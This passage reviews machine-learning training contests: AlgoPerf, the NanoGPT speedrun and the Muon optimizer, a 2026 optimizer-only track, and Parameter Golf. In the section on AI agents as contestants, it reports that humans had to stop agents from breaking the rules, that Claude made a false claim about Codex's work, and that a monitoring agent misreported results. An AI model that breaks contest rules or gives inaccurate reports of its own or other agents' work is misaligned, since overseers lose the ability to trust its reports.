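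These measures make it unlikely that anyone manipulated the times. Dahl's entries came third and fifth in one track and well below the baseline in the other. The remaining concern is that an entrant who helped choose the workloads and time limits has influenced the rules and knows what an entry will face long before an outsider does. CASP avoids this by not letting its assessors compete in the part they assess. AlgoPerf might find that hard to copy, since few people outside training-algorithm research could build such a contest.

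### Known targets and small models

Entrants know the workloads, the targets and the time limits before they submit. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* lists this among the main differences from ordinary practice. A person with a new problem does not know what error is achievable or how long to train, and must decide when to stop. AlgoPerf leaves out that part of the work. The targets also use public validation data, so entrants can run each workload as often as their computing resources allow and adjust their settings to it.

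The results suggest this has not made the contest easy. An entry has to use one setting, or one short list of settings, on all the workloads, and after two rounds no entry has reached all the targets. The language model added for 2026 was also a rough test of the 2024 self-tuning winner on a new problem, because Defazio's team had chosen its main settings before the workload existed. The winner reached the target in 27% of the time limit in JAX, tied for the fastest of all 13 entries, but missed it in PyTorch, where the batch size was different.

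The models are a larger limitation. In 2024 most were of types already several years old, and none was the kind of language model on which companies now spend most of their training budgets. The model added in 2026 can reach its target within hours on four GPUs. Dahl and colleagues argue that results at this scale are informative about other scales, but admit that direct measurements on much larger and smaller systems would be better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank on larger models. Others dispute this, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a ranking on small models will hold on larger ones.

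The top entry in 2026 missed the target on the new language model workload, while the genuine AdEMAMix entry, which came twelfth overall, tied for the fastest time. For someone who trains only language models, the results on that workload are more relevant than the total score.

### From winning to being used

*Purifying Shampoo* started from the winning Shampoo code, and the study of hyperparameter-free methods used the contest's workloads, score and published times. Researchers have thus begun to use AlgoPerf as a common standard, which was one of its organizers' aims. Dahl and colleagues' argument, however, requires adoption by practitioners, which would be a stronger form of success.

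Even if practitioners use the winning algorithms, the contest may not be the reason. Meta's engineers described their Distributed Shampoo code in 2023, before the contest, so Meta may have had its own reasons to use it. Kasimbeg and colleagues mention renewed interest in methods such as Muon since the first round, but Muon did not compete in 2024, and they do not say that AlgoPerf caused the interest.

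The winners meet some of the conditions for changing practice. Their code is public and free, and practitioners can try it on existing networks without redesigning them. The winners' margins are less compelling. Shampoo's 28% saving would be valuable to anyone with a large computing bill, but it falls to 19% against the best-tuned familiar methods in the same contest, and Shampoo is harder to implement. In the 2026 self-tuning results, the already familiar AdamW came second with good settings.

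## The NanoGPT speedrun and the spread of the Muon optimizer

Unlike AlgoPerf, which fixes the network and tests each entry on several workloads, the NanoGPT speedrun has one workload and lets contestants change almost everything about it. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started the speedrun in 2024 and used it to introduce a new optimizer, Muon. Within about a year, two Chinese companies had trained large language models with Muon or a variant of it. Of the contest-winning training methods covered here, Muon has had the most visible effect on practice.

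### The rules

Contestants train a small language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The starting point was a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with 124 million parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had trained this copy in 45 minutes. The score is the model's loss on validation text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages:

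loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is about 10.5 million tokens. The target is 3.28, the level Karpathy's model reached. Since e^3.28 is about 27, a model at the target is roughly as uncertain as if it had to choose between 27 equally likely tokens each time.

Under the rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants may not alter the sequence of training or validation tokens, but they can change the network, the optimizer, the batch size and most of the software. One contestant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by dividing the text into tokens differently. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record.

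Because the loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss is at or below 3.28, at a significance level of 1%. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a Yale student describes an entry he made with two classmates in May 2026. Its average loss over ten runs was 3.27865, with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error was 0.00105/√10, or about 0.00033, so the average was about four standard errors below the target.

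The validation text is public, so contestants can tune their programs to it. The measured time also excludes compilation, which translates the program into fast GPU code. For the three-minute record, compilation took around five minutes. Jordan later banned a setting that saved about three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compilation.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

| Date | Main change | Record |
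|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Karpathy's version | 45 minutes |
| June 2024 | better learning rate, new way of encoding word positions | 31.4 minutes |
| Early October 2024 | Muon | 24.9 minutes |
| Mid-October 2024 | several updates to the network | 15.2 minutes |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a new software tool | 5.03 minutes |
| January 2025 | merged matrices, changes to attention and Muon | 2.99 minutes |
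| March 2026 | many small changes | 1.43 minutes |
| May 2026 | the Yale students' change to attention | 81.2 seconds |
| By October 2026 | at least six changes at once | 39.9 seconds |
| October 2026 | hints from a lookup table | 6.7 seconds |

The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had by then applied a long list of optimizations, and many of the improvements that followed had not appeared anywhere outside the contest's code.

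Each record is something like a controlled experiment, because contestants start from the previous winner's code and usually change only a few things. It is therefore easier to tell why an entry won than it was with AlexNet, which differed from its rivals in almost every respect. The 39.9-second record is an exception because it introduced a new set of optimizers, a smaller network and lower-precision arithmetic together, so the optimizers' contribution cannot be determined from the time.

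By 2026, even a small gain took a lot of work. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made the result worse. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps saved 1.6 seconds on their machine but raised the average loss to 3.283, just above the target, so they needed another change that lowered the loss without adding much time. The one that worked let each part of the attention mechanism subtract a learned share of information that the network already had elsewhere. With this change and 30 fewer steps, the model met the target 0.55 seconds faster, a saving of 0.7%.

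They also tested four other optimizers, including AdEMAMix and a schedule-free version of Adam, without success. They attribute this to the methods' slow running averages, which need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, more than the whole run contains. A schedule-free optimizer won AlgoPerf's self-tuning track twice, so these failures are weak evidence against such methods on longer runs.

The latest time, reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), is a sixth of the previous record. Brunborg uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as a record-setting model trained on in early 2025. The validation text includes passages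 from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only a few times in those 37 billion tokens. On a group of these passages, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 and Brunborg's had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, though most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

This is a very large improvement on the contest's task, but it comes from looking up text, so it is almost no evidence of which training algorithm adjusts a network's weights best. A contest that lets people change almost anything rewards whatever lowers the time, and by late 2026 changing the optimizer was no longer the main way to do that.

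### How Muon works

Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW treats it as a collection of separate numbers. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. In language models, the updates from SGD and Adam usually have a few large singular values and many tiny ones, so training moves the weights mainly in a few directions. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) speculate in *Muon* that the neglected directions are also important for learning. Muon makes all the singular values of each update about equal.

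At each step, it computes

M = μ × old M + G

O = NewtonSchulz(M)

new W = W − η × O

where G is the matrix of gradients, η is the learning rate, and μ, often 0.95, determines how slowly old gradients fade. Ideally, O would have the same directions as M but with every singular value equal to 1. Calculating the singular values directly would be too slow, so Muon approximates this result using only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

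It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which leaves no singular value above 1. Calling the result X, it then repeats the following calculation five times:

new X = 3.4445 × X − 4.7750 × (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 × (X Xᵀ)² X

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration. It keeps the directions and changes each singular value s to

3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Suppose M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. Muon first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the divisor is √(100 + 1 + 0.01), or about 10.05.

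| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In M | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After the division | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| After step 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 | 0.034 |
| After step 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 | 0.118 |
| After step 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 | 0.398 |
| After step 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 | 1.090 |
| After step 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.697 |

The first direction starts 100 times as strong as the third, and they end up almost equal. The values jump between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at 1. Jordan chose the three coefficients to enlarge small values quickly, by a factor of about 3.4 per step, and found that errors of up to about 0.3 did not harm training.

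Muon is closely related to Shampoo. If Shampoo calculated its two tables from the current gradient alone, instead of from running averages, it would produce exactly the matrix that Muon approximates. Muon avoids Shampoo's slow calculation of matrix roots and works with 16-bit numbers.

The Newton–Schulz steps increase the arithmetic of training by a fraction of at most about T × m / B, where T is the number of these steps, m the width of the network and B the number of tokens per batch. For an early speedrun record, that is 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%. The fraction is much larger with small batches. Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network, so AdamW still trains the input and output layers and any weights that do not form a matrix.

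A 2022 paper by Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had described a very similar method. That method applied momentum at a different point and computed the singular values directly, which is slow. Tuddenham's team reported that well-tuned SGD with momentum did better, and Jordan suggests that this is why the paper attracted little attention. The speedrun gave Jordan a reason to make the method faster and a public way to show that it worked.

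### Jordan's argument for contests

At the end of the post that introduced Muon, Jordan argues that companies spend billions of dollars on training and would welcome a cheaper method, yet they had ignored nearly all the optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW. He concludes that the research must be at fault, and that the most common problem is a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. He proposes that researchers should, whenever possible, show that new training methods succeed in a competitive task.

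Jordan gave two reasons why such a task helps. First, the baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tried hard to improve. Second, later contestants can correct a mistaken claim. A step of Muon takes longer than a step of AdamW, so if AdamW with better settings needed as few steps, anyone could set a new record by switching back to it. When Jordan wrote the post, seven researchers had set 12 further records, all still using Muon. He argued that readers therefore did not have to trust him, as long as they believed that some contestants knew how to tune AdamW and wanted the record.

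The first reason was weak in Muon's own case. On the day of Muon's first record, a skeptic had no more protection against a weak baseline than with an ordinary paper, because Jordan himself had set the AdamW record of 31.4 minutes that Muon beat, and the only earlier entry was Karpathy's. Karpathy's software already used the GPUs efficiently, but Jordan had still made training 1.43 times as fast by tuning the learning rate and changing how the network encoded positions. Muon's first record run was 1.26 times as fast as Jordan's AdamW run, and an improved version a week later was 1.41 times as fast.

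The second reason is stronger, because it relies on what rivals did afterwards. They had the code, a simple target and public credit to gain. At least one researcher adapted the speedrun program to SOAP, but SOAP does not appear among the early records. This evidence also weakened over time, because contestants kept the changes to the network that worked well with Muon. Putting AdamW back into a 2026 record would therefore test it on a network developed around Muon. The list of records also omits failed attempts to replace Muon, so it doesn't show how hard people tried.

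Jordan's explanation for the lack of adoption is also incomplete. Netflix decided against using the winning entry of its own contest because of the engineering work it required, and a company may keep AdamW for similar reasons even when it believes a new optimizer is better.

### What the 77 records consisted of

In April 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a classification of the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors. Together, the records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR's researcher reviewed each record's code with the help of an AI coding assistant and judged how original its main idea was and where it came from.

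Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. A shallow change might be a newer version of a library or a different hyperparameter, while a moderate one needs some expertise. FlexAttention, for example, cut the time by 30% in one record, but the contestant's main work was moving the program to a tool that others had built. Deeper ideas multiplied the speed by the remaining factor of about 1.5.

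| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times |

Muon was the only invented idea in the first 20 records. Its first record accounts for a speedup factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 for all the other inventions combined. A third of the later records included invented ideas, but by then there was much less training time left to save.

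METR classifies Muon as the contest's breakthrough, a label it reserves for new research that others adopt widely. Because the label already requires wide adoption, it is not independent evidence that the speedrun finds methods worth adopting. METR's other classifications are also subjective, but most borderline cases would have to be reclassified before deeper ideas accounted for most of the speedup.

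*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* sorts the records by the part of the system they changed and finds that changes to the network's design contributed most to the speedup. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer calculations. More efficient use of the hardware and other software improvements made training only about 1.1 times faster, partly because Karpathy's program was already well optimized. Most of the progress was therefore algorithmic in a broad sense, but a contest with a fixed network, such as AlgoPerf, would have excluded much of it.

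As the speedrun's times get shorter, loading data and preparing the GPUs take up a larger share of the total. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* recommends measuring calculations and data instead of seconds. The speedrun also has a track that counts training steps. The company Prime Intellect has entered this track with AI agents.

### Small models and large ones

Many of the speedrun's gains may not carry over to the models companies care about, which can be thousands of times larger. Jordan concedes that some techniques are unlikely to work at scale, particularly those that constrain the network, such as a limit on its output scores. He also points out that nobody can fully answer the objection, because there is always a larger model to try.

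His main evidence is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the contest model. Trained with the October 2024 speedrun program, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. On eight H100s, Jordan's team needed 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. If these figures describe the same run, Muon reduced the cost by a factor of 1.33, and the other changes reduced it by a factor of nearly 1.9. Muon's advantage was almost the same as the factor of 1.35 the team reports for the small model.

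*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also finds similar gains at both model sizes, slightly larger on the small model. But Muon's inventors made the comparison of optimizers, and Wen and colleagues later measured a speedup of only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, though others dispute that result.

The speedrun can also miss good methods. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest gains in efficiency come from innovations that help more as models grow. Such a method might not help at 124 million parameters. Contestants would then drop it after a few trial runs, as the Yale students dropped the optimizers that needed more than 1,500 steps.

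### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Jordan wrote in the post that, at the end of 2024, it was still unclear whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, or whether a large cluster could share the Newton–Schulz calculations efficiently.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, took up these questions in a 2025 report, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Switching to Muon helped about as much as doubling the computing power, according to Lingle's summary in *AdamW or Muon?*. This roughly twofold gain is well above Jordan's 1.35 and the 1.4 that Wen's team found for the best optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW, so part of the gain may come from Moonshot's baseline.

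Moonshot also made Muon easier to adopt. A company that has used AdamW for years knows which learning rates work for its models, and the original Muon needed different ones. In a matrix with A rows and B columns whose singular values are all 1, the typical size of an entry is

1 / √max(A, B)

The original update has a typical size of about 0.032 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and 0.016 for a 4,000 by 1,000 matrix, so it shrinks as matrices grow. Moonshot multiplies the learning rate by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical size to 0.2 for both, in line with AdamW's updates. According to PyTorch's documentation, Muon can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

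Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a variant of Muon. *Muon vs MuonClip vs Muon+AdamW for Fine-Tuning* explains that MuonClip adds a limit inside the attention layers to keep very large training runs stable. A contest whose runs last a few minutes could hardly have shown that this limit was needed.

METR names GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as a second large model trained with Muon. In September 2025, Wen's team still described Kimi K2 as the notable exception to a general lack of adoption. Jordan and colleagues also mention Essential AI, a company led by Ashish Vaswani, a co-inventor of the transformer. Its researchers tested Muon on models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that it remained more data-efficient than AdamW even at very large batch sizes.

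Other companies have since built Muon into standard tools. PyTorch includes it and offers Jordan's and Moonshot's methods of setting the learning rate. NVIDIA supports optimizers of this kind in Megatron, its software for training on many GPUs. One option lets each GPU process only its own part of a matrix, which reduces communication between GPUs but gives a somewhat different update. These tools show demand for Muon, but not how many companies use it for their main models.

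The speedrun's other techniques have spread too, at least among people training small models. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that many recent improvements to his nanochat program came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). After three hours of training, costing about $73, a nanochat model could now beat the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI's training run cost roughly $43,000, though cheaper hardware and better data explain much of the difference.

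The order of events suggests that the record brought Muon to Moonshot's attention and that the company's own larger tests convinced it. Before using Muon in its main model, Moonshot compared it with AdamW at a larger scale, then changed the learning rate rule and later added the clipping. Merck had been similarly careful with the neural networks that won its contest. Still, the speedrun gave Moonshot working code and a language modeling result that several rivals had failed to overturn, which a paper might not have provided.

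## The 2026 optimizer-only leaderboard: tuning disputes and AI contestants

Contestants in the original NanoGPT speedrun may change both the network and the optimizer, so a record alone does not show whether the optimizer was good. In spring 2026 Keller Jordan opened Track 3 of the speedrun, which fixes the network, data and batch size. Contestants may change only the optimizer and closely related settings, and the score is the number of steps needed to reach the target. Within weeks an AI agent held the record, and by June researchers were arguing about whether each optimizer had received a fair amount of tuning.

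### Steps instead of seconds

The model is still a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the target is still a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), contestants can change the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the weight decay and how the weights are initialized. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as one forward and one backward pass over 524,288 tokens. An optimizer therefore can't gain by calculating two gradients per step, as SAM did in AlgoPerf's trial entries.

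*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that the track accepts methods that are slow in wall-clock time, provided they need fewer steps. Researchers can enter a rough version of an optimizer before writing fast code for it. Contestants also no longer need eight H100s. Hu's team did some runs on a single RTX 5090, a gaming GPU.

*Leaderboard*, a page for a group of AI agents working on the track, lists Jordan's opening results of April 26. Wen and colleagues used the track's public logs to test Hyperball, their replacement for weight decay. The table combines these figures with later ones.

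| Entry | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, opening baseline | 5,625 | *Leaderboard* |
| Adam with Hyperball | 4,875 | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon, opening baseline | 3,500 | *Leaderboard* |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | Wen and colleagues |
| A SOAP variant with Hyperball | 3,125 | Wen and colleagues |
| Best human entry in mid-May | 2,990 | Prime Intellect |
| Record before Hu's entry (Muon, SOAP and other parts) | 2,690 | Hu and colleagues |
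| The same program with Hu's form of momentum | 2,635 | Hu and colleagues |

Every step uses the same amount of data, so the ratio of two optimizers' step counts is also the ratio of the data they need. In the opening results, AdamW needed 1.6 times as much data as Muon. Wen's team had found that a carefully tuned AdamW needed only about 1.4 times as much as the best optimizers, so the AdamW baseline may have been weak. Contestants have little reason to check, because reducing AdamW's step count from 5,625 to, say, 5,000 would not win the track.

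A step count also leaves out the extra time that some optimizers need for each step. PhysMuon, an optimizer by Hu and colleagues, reached the target in 3,085 steps, at least 5% fewer than their tuned Muon baseline, which had not reached it after 3,250. But each PhysMuon step took 1.5% to 2.9% longer. Among the timed runs that reached the target, PhysMuon was on average only 3% faster.

The runs are also short. After 3,250 steps, the model has trained on 1.7 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter, compared with the usual guideline of 20. Kasimbeg and colleagues object that the speedrun's short runs may not fully show how much an optimizer helps over longer ones, and this objection also applies to the new track.

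### How repeated runs guard against luck

As in the original speedrun, an entry must beat the target by more than luck could easily explain. The required margin depends on the number of runs, each with its own random start, or seed. In Hu and colleagues' version,

(3.28 − average loss) × √n ≥ 0.004

where n is the number of seeds. A single run must reach 3.276. The average of four runs must reach 3.278, and the average of eight about 3.2786. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so the rule asks for roughly three times the typical chance error of the average. A program whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 1,000 attempts.

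That is a strict test for one program but a much weaker one for a contestant who tries thousands of settings. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes a sensible precaution for its own AI agent. After the search, the researchers rerun the chosen optimizer with two seeds that the search didn't use. This doesn't protect against settings that suit the public validation text in particular.

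Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Hu and colleagues got 2,645 steps when they repeated their 2,635-step result on another GPU. They also reran the track's official tuned Muon baseline on their machine with eight seeds, and it failed to pass within 3,250 steps.

The rules must be exact if programs are going to follow them. *Leaderboard* has a clear rule for a single run, which must score below 3.275. But for several runs, it requires the agents to divide the margin by √n and check that the result is below 0.005. Read literally, this second rule would accept a model with a loss of 3.30.

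### Shampoo against Muon

Shampoo had won AlgoPerf's 2024 contest against well-tuned rivals, and Muon had originated in the speedrun, so the new track was a natural place to compare them. The account of the June events comes from summaries on the news aggregator Digg, which are weaker evidence than the track's own logs.

Jordan ran Shampoo, and it needed more steps than Muon. Rohan Anil, who had led earlier work on using Shampoo for large networks, then changed its settings and cut the count by more than 700 steps, partly with an undocumented setting. His version took 3,325 steps, the same as the Muon baseline at the time. Konstantin Mishchenko, one of the inventors of Schedule-Free AdamW, retuned Muon and cut its count to 3,250 steps. Zachary Nado, one of AlgoPerf's designers, asked for the two optimizers to have equal tuning budgets.

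If these figures are right, Jordan's Shampoo run took more than 4,000 steps, and tuning removed more than nine times as many steps as the final 75-step gap between the two optimizers. That lead is only about 2%, so another round of tuning could reverse it.

The episode supports open contests in one respect. Jordan invented Muon, so his Shampoo run had the usual weakness of a baseline run by a rival. Because the task and the target were public, Anil, who knew Shampoo, could quickly show that the run was unrepresentative by replying with a better run of the same task. In the dispute over RAdam, the correction had needed a separate study.

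But the contest had no rule for deciding when the comparison was over. Each side could improve its optimizer after seeing the other's result, and the step counts didn't show how many runs it took to reach them. Nado's proposal would help, though an equal budget is hard to define. Speedrun contestants had been tuning Muon for similar small models since 2024, so even if the organizers had given each side 100 new runs, Muon would still have benefited from that earlier work.

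Because the setting was undocumented, a practitioner who had downloaded Shampoo and followed its instructions would probably have got a result closer to Jordan's than to Anil's, even though Anil's run is better evidence of what Shampoo can do. AlgoPerf handles this by requiring each entrant to submit tuning rules with the optimizer.

### Borrowed settings and moving baselines

Contestants quickly adopt good settings from each other's entries. In a post listed by Backlist, Jordan describes an improved result that used two settings from other contestants' runs with NorMuon, a variant of Muon. One was a learning rate of 0.035, and the other was measuring the final loss 25 steps before the learning-rate schedule ended.

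The second setting lowers the step count without changing the optimizer's basic rule. A longer schedule can help the model reach the target before the schedule ends, and the contest doesn't count the remaining steps. Prime Intellect reports an AI entry with a schedule of 3,050 steps that crossed the target at about 2,920. The rules allow this, but the optimizer's name alone doesn't show that part of the reduction in steps came from the schedule.

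Retuned baselines also affect earlier claims. Wen and colleagues cited the track as evidence that Hyperball improves Muon. Their Muon with Hyperball took 3,325 steps, but the official baseline for ordinary Muon now takes 3,250. Hyperball might gain as much from further tuning, so it could still be better. They also reported that NorMuon reached a loss of 3.2778 with Hyperball and 3.2789 with weight decay, both after 3,250 steps. The difference of 0.0011 is slightly smaller than the typical variation between single runs.

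Researchers have also started using the track in papers about new optimizers. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) introduces HyMuon, which adds a long memory of old gradients to Muon. In the largest experiment, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers tuned HyMuon but took Muon's settings from a paper that introduced a different rival to Muon. HyMuon ended with a loss of 2.777 and Muon with 2.903. In a smaller test that followed Semenov and colleagues' published setup, HyMuon beat Muon by only 0.04 and tied with AdEMAMix.

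The two tests used different models and data, so the smaller lead does not prove that the first Muon baseline was weak. But readers have learned to distrust comparisons like the first one. The paper also evaluates its optimizer on the new track, where the Muon baseline comes from people who wanted Muon to do well.

### Ten thousand runs by AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could repeat what human contestants had already done. Agents received the code of one speedrun record and had to reproduce the next, for 19 records in all. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed descriptions of the improvement.

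A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), work on the new track for about two weeks using its idle GPUs. Together they did about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 H200 GPU-hours.

| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, before the agents exchanged notes | 3,100 | 3,296 |
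| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Claude Code's entry took 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry. People intervened in the agents' work about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first session.

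The agents were good at searching for settings and combining known methods. Between the first and second sessions in the table, Prime Intellect ran another in which every idea had to pass a novelty test, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Their later gains relied heavily on other contestants' work. The central part of Claude Code's record was Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that a contestant called nilin had published. Claude Code found it only after someone restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries during a run.

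The agents also made a common human mistake: they did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, so they may have rejected some good methods too early. Prime Intellect gives Shampoo and SOAP in the first session as an example, and SOAP later became part of both agents' best programs.

The agents' reports were not always reliable either. Claude wrongly claimed that Codex had not repeated any results with new seeds during the novelty session. A monitoring agent based on Claude gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. Prime Intellect's staff caught both errors by checking the logs. A contest that agents enter still needs a scorer that does not rely on what they report about themselves or each other.

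Prime Intellect calls its experiments rough and regards them as a lower limit on what agents could do at the time. Two models failed to find new ideas in one session, which is weak evidence about what later models can invent.

### The August comparison of 18 models

In August Prime Intellect published a larger comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. The agents' baseline was 3,290 steps, and no model matched the human record, which had by then fallen to 2,600. The table shows some of the results.

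| Model | Best result | Best within 24 hours | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 3,010 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 3,045 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 3,125 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 3,160 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 3,100 | 3.4 days |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 3,120 | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, but its run was by far the longest. After 24 hours it led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, compared with 194 at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 after 24 hours but behind it at the end. Nado's request for equal budgets therefore applies to AI contestants too, and Prime Intellect's page lets readers compare the models at a budget they choose.

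Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with different harnesses (the software through which a model runs code and keeps notes) and found that the choice of harness mattered little compared with the noise between runs. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one harness and 2,974 with another, so the ten-step gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5 is no reason to prefer either.

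GPT-5.5 did much worse in August than in May, when it reached 2,950 steps. The May project lasted about two weeks, with human help and notes carried over from earlier sessions, while the August run lasted about a day. An agent's result on this track therefore depends heavily on the search conditions as well as the model.

### What a rank means when search is cheap

The two agents used 14,000 GPU hours in May, all to lower one number for one small model. That was about half of what Semenov and colleagues used to compare 11 optimizers. Few human contestants would have the patience for 10,000 runs, so readers of a ranking could once assume that nobody had tuned an entry that much. Now that agents can do the tuning, an entry may lead because its owner had more idle GPUs.

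The winning programs have also become harder to describe. Claude Code's record combined Contra-Muon with SOAP for some of the weights, a changed learning-rate schedule and several limits on the size of the weights and updates. The agents tended to add parts and seldom tried removing them. When Claude Code removed parts one at a time and retuned some of the others, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some parts had been hurting performance. A company that wanted to use the result would have to find out which of the remaining parts help on its own models.

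Contestants can still learn something definite from such a program if they change one part at a time. Hu and colleagues took the 2,690-step record, replaced only its momentum with a combination of a fast and a slow average, and saved 55 steps. They also tested the full PhysMuon method outside the contest. On a model with 302 million parameters, its loss was 0.018 lower than Muon's, compared with 0.011 lower on the contest model. On five tasks that involve predicting the forces between atoms, it lowered the error by 7% to 21%. These tests, although run by the method's inventors, are better evidence that it is generally useful than saving another 55 steps on the leaderboard would be.

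METR (2026) similarly warns that the agents themselves could plausibly find good solutions to textbook or toy problems yet be unable to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading AI companies use.

Automated search could also make comparisons between optimizers fairer. In the August comparison, different agents worked on the same task. An organizer could instead give one agent the same number of runs with each optimizer and publish the best result after 10, 100 and 1,000 runs. This would come close to the equal budgets that Nado wanted and show which optimizers do well with little tuning. The comparison would not be perfectly neutral, because the agent might be better at tuning Muon than a newer, less familiar method.

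### Parameter Golf and the limits of permitted methods

OpenAI ran a related contest, Parameter Golf, from March 18 to April 30, 2026. According to the rules on Mintlify, contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model. The compressed model and its code together had to fit into 16 million bytes. The score was the number of bits per byte,

BPB = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each correct token of the validation text and B is the length of that text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allowed contestants to split the text into tokens in their own way. The baseline scored 1.2244. A new record had to be better by 0.005 nats, or about 0.0072 bits, with a significance level of 1%.

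Contestants could change the optimizer, the network and much else, and the main disputes concerned what a program could do during the test. One method continued to train the model on the validation text. Maine reports in *Parameter Golf* that ten passes over this text lowered the score by 0.059, but the organizers banned the practice and closed the submissions that relied on it. They allowed a version in which the program predicts each token and is scored on it before training on it, which lowered the score by 0.037. A program that makes repeated passes, by contrast, has already seen the answers it is about to predict.

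The organizers also banned n-gram caching, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the same short token sequence. Maio writes in *Return to the Competition* that the ban came on March 27 and applied to existing submissions, including one of his that had scored 0.9642. The main NanoGPT speedrun later used hints from a similar table in its 6.7-second run. Whether such a method counts as a legitimate improvement depends on what the organizers want to measure, and Parameter Golf's organizers made part of that clear only after contestants had done the work.

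OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that AI agents made it harder to review and score submissions and to decide who deserved credit for an idea. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. It found that some of the strongest entries came from careful tuning of existing components.
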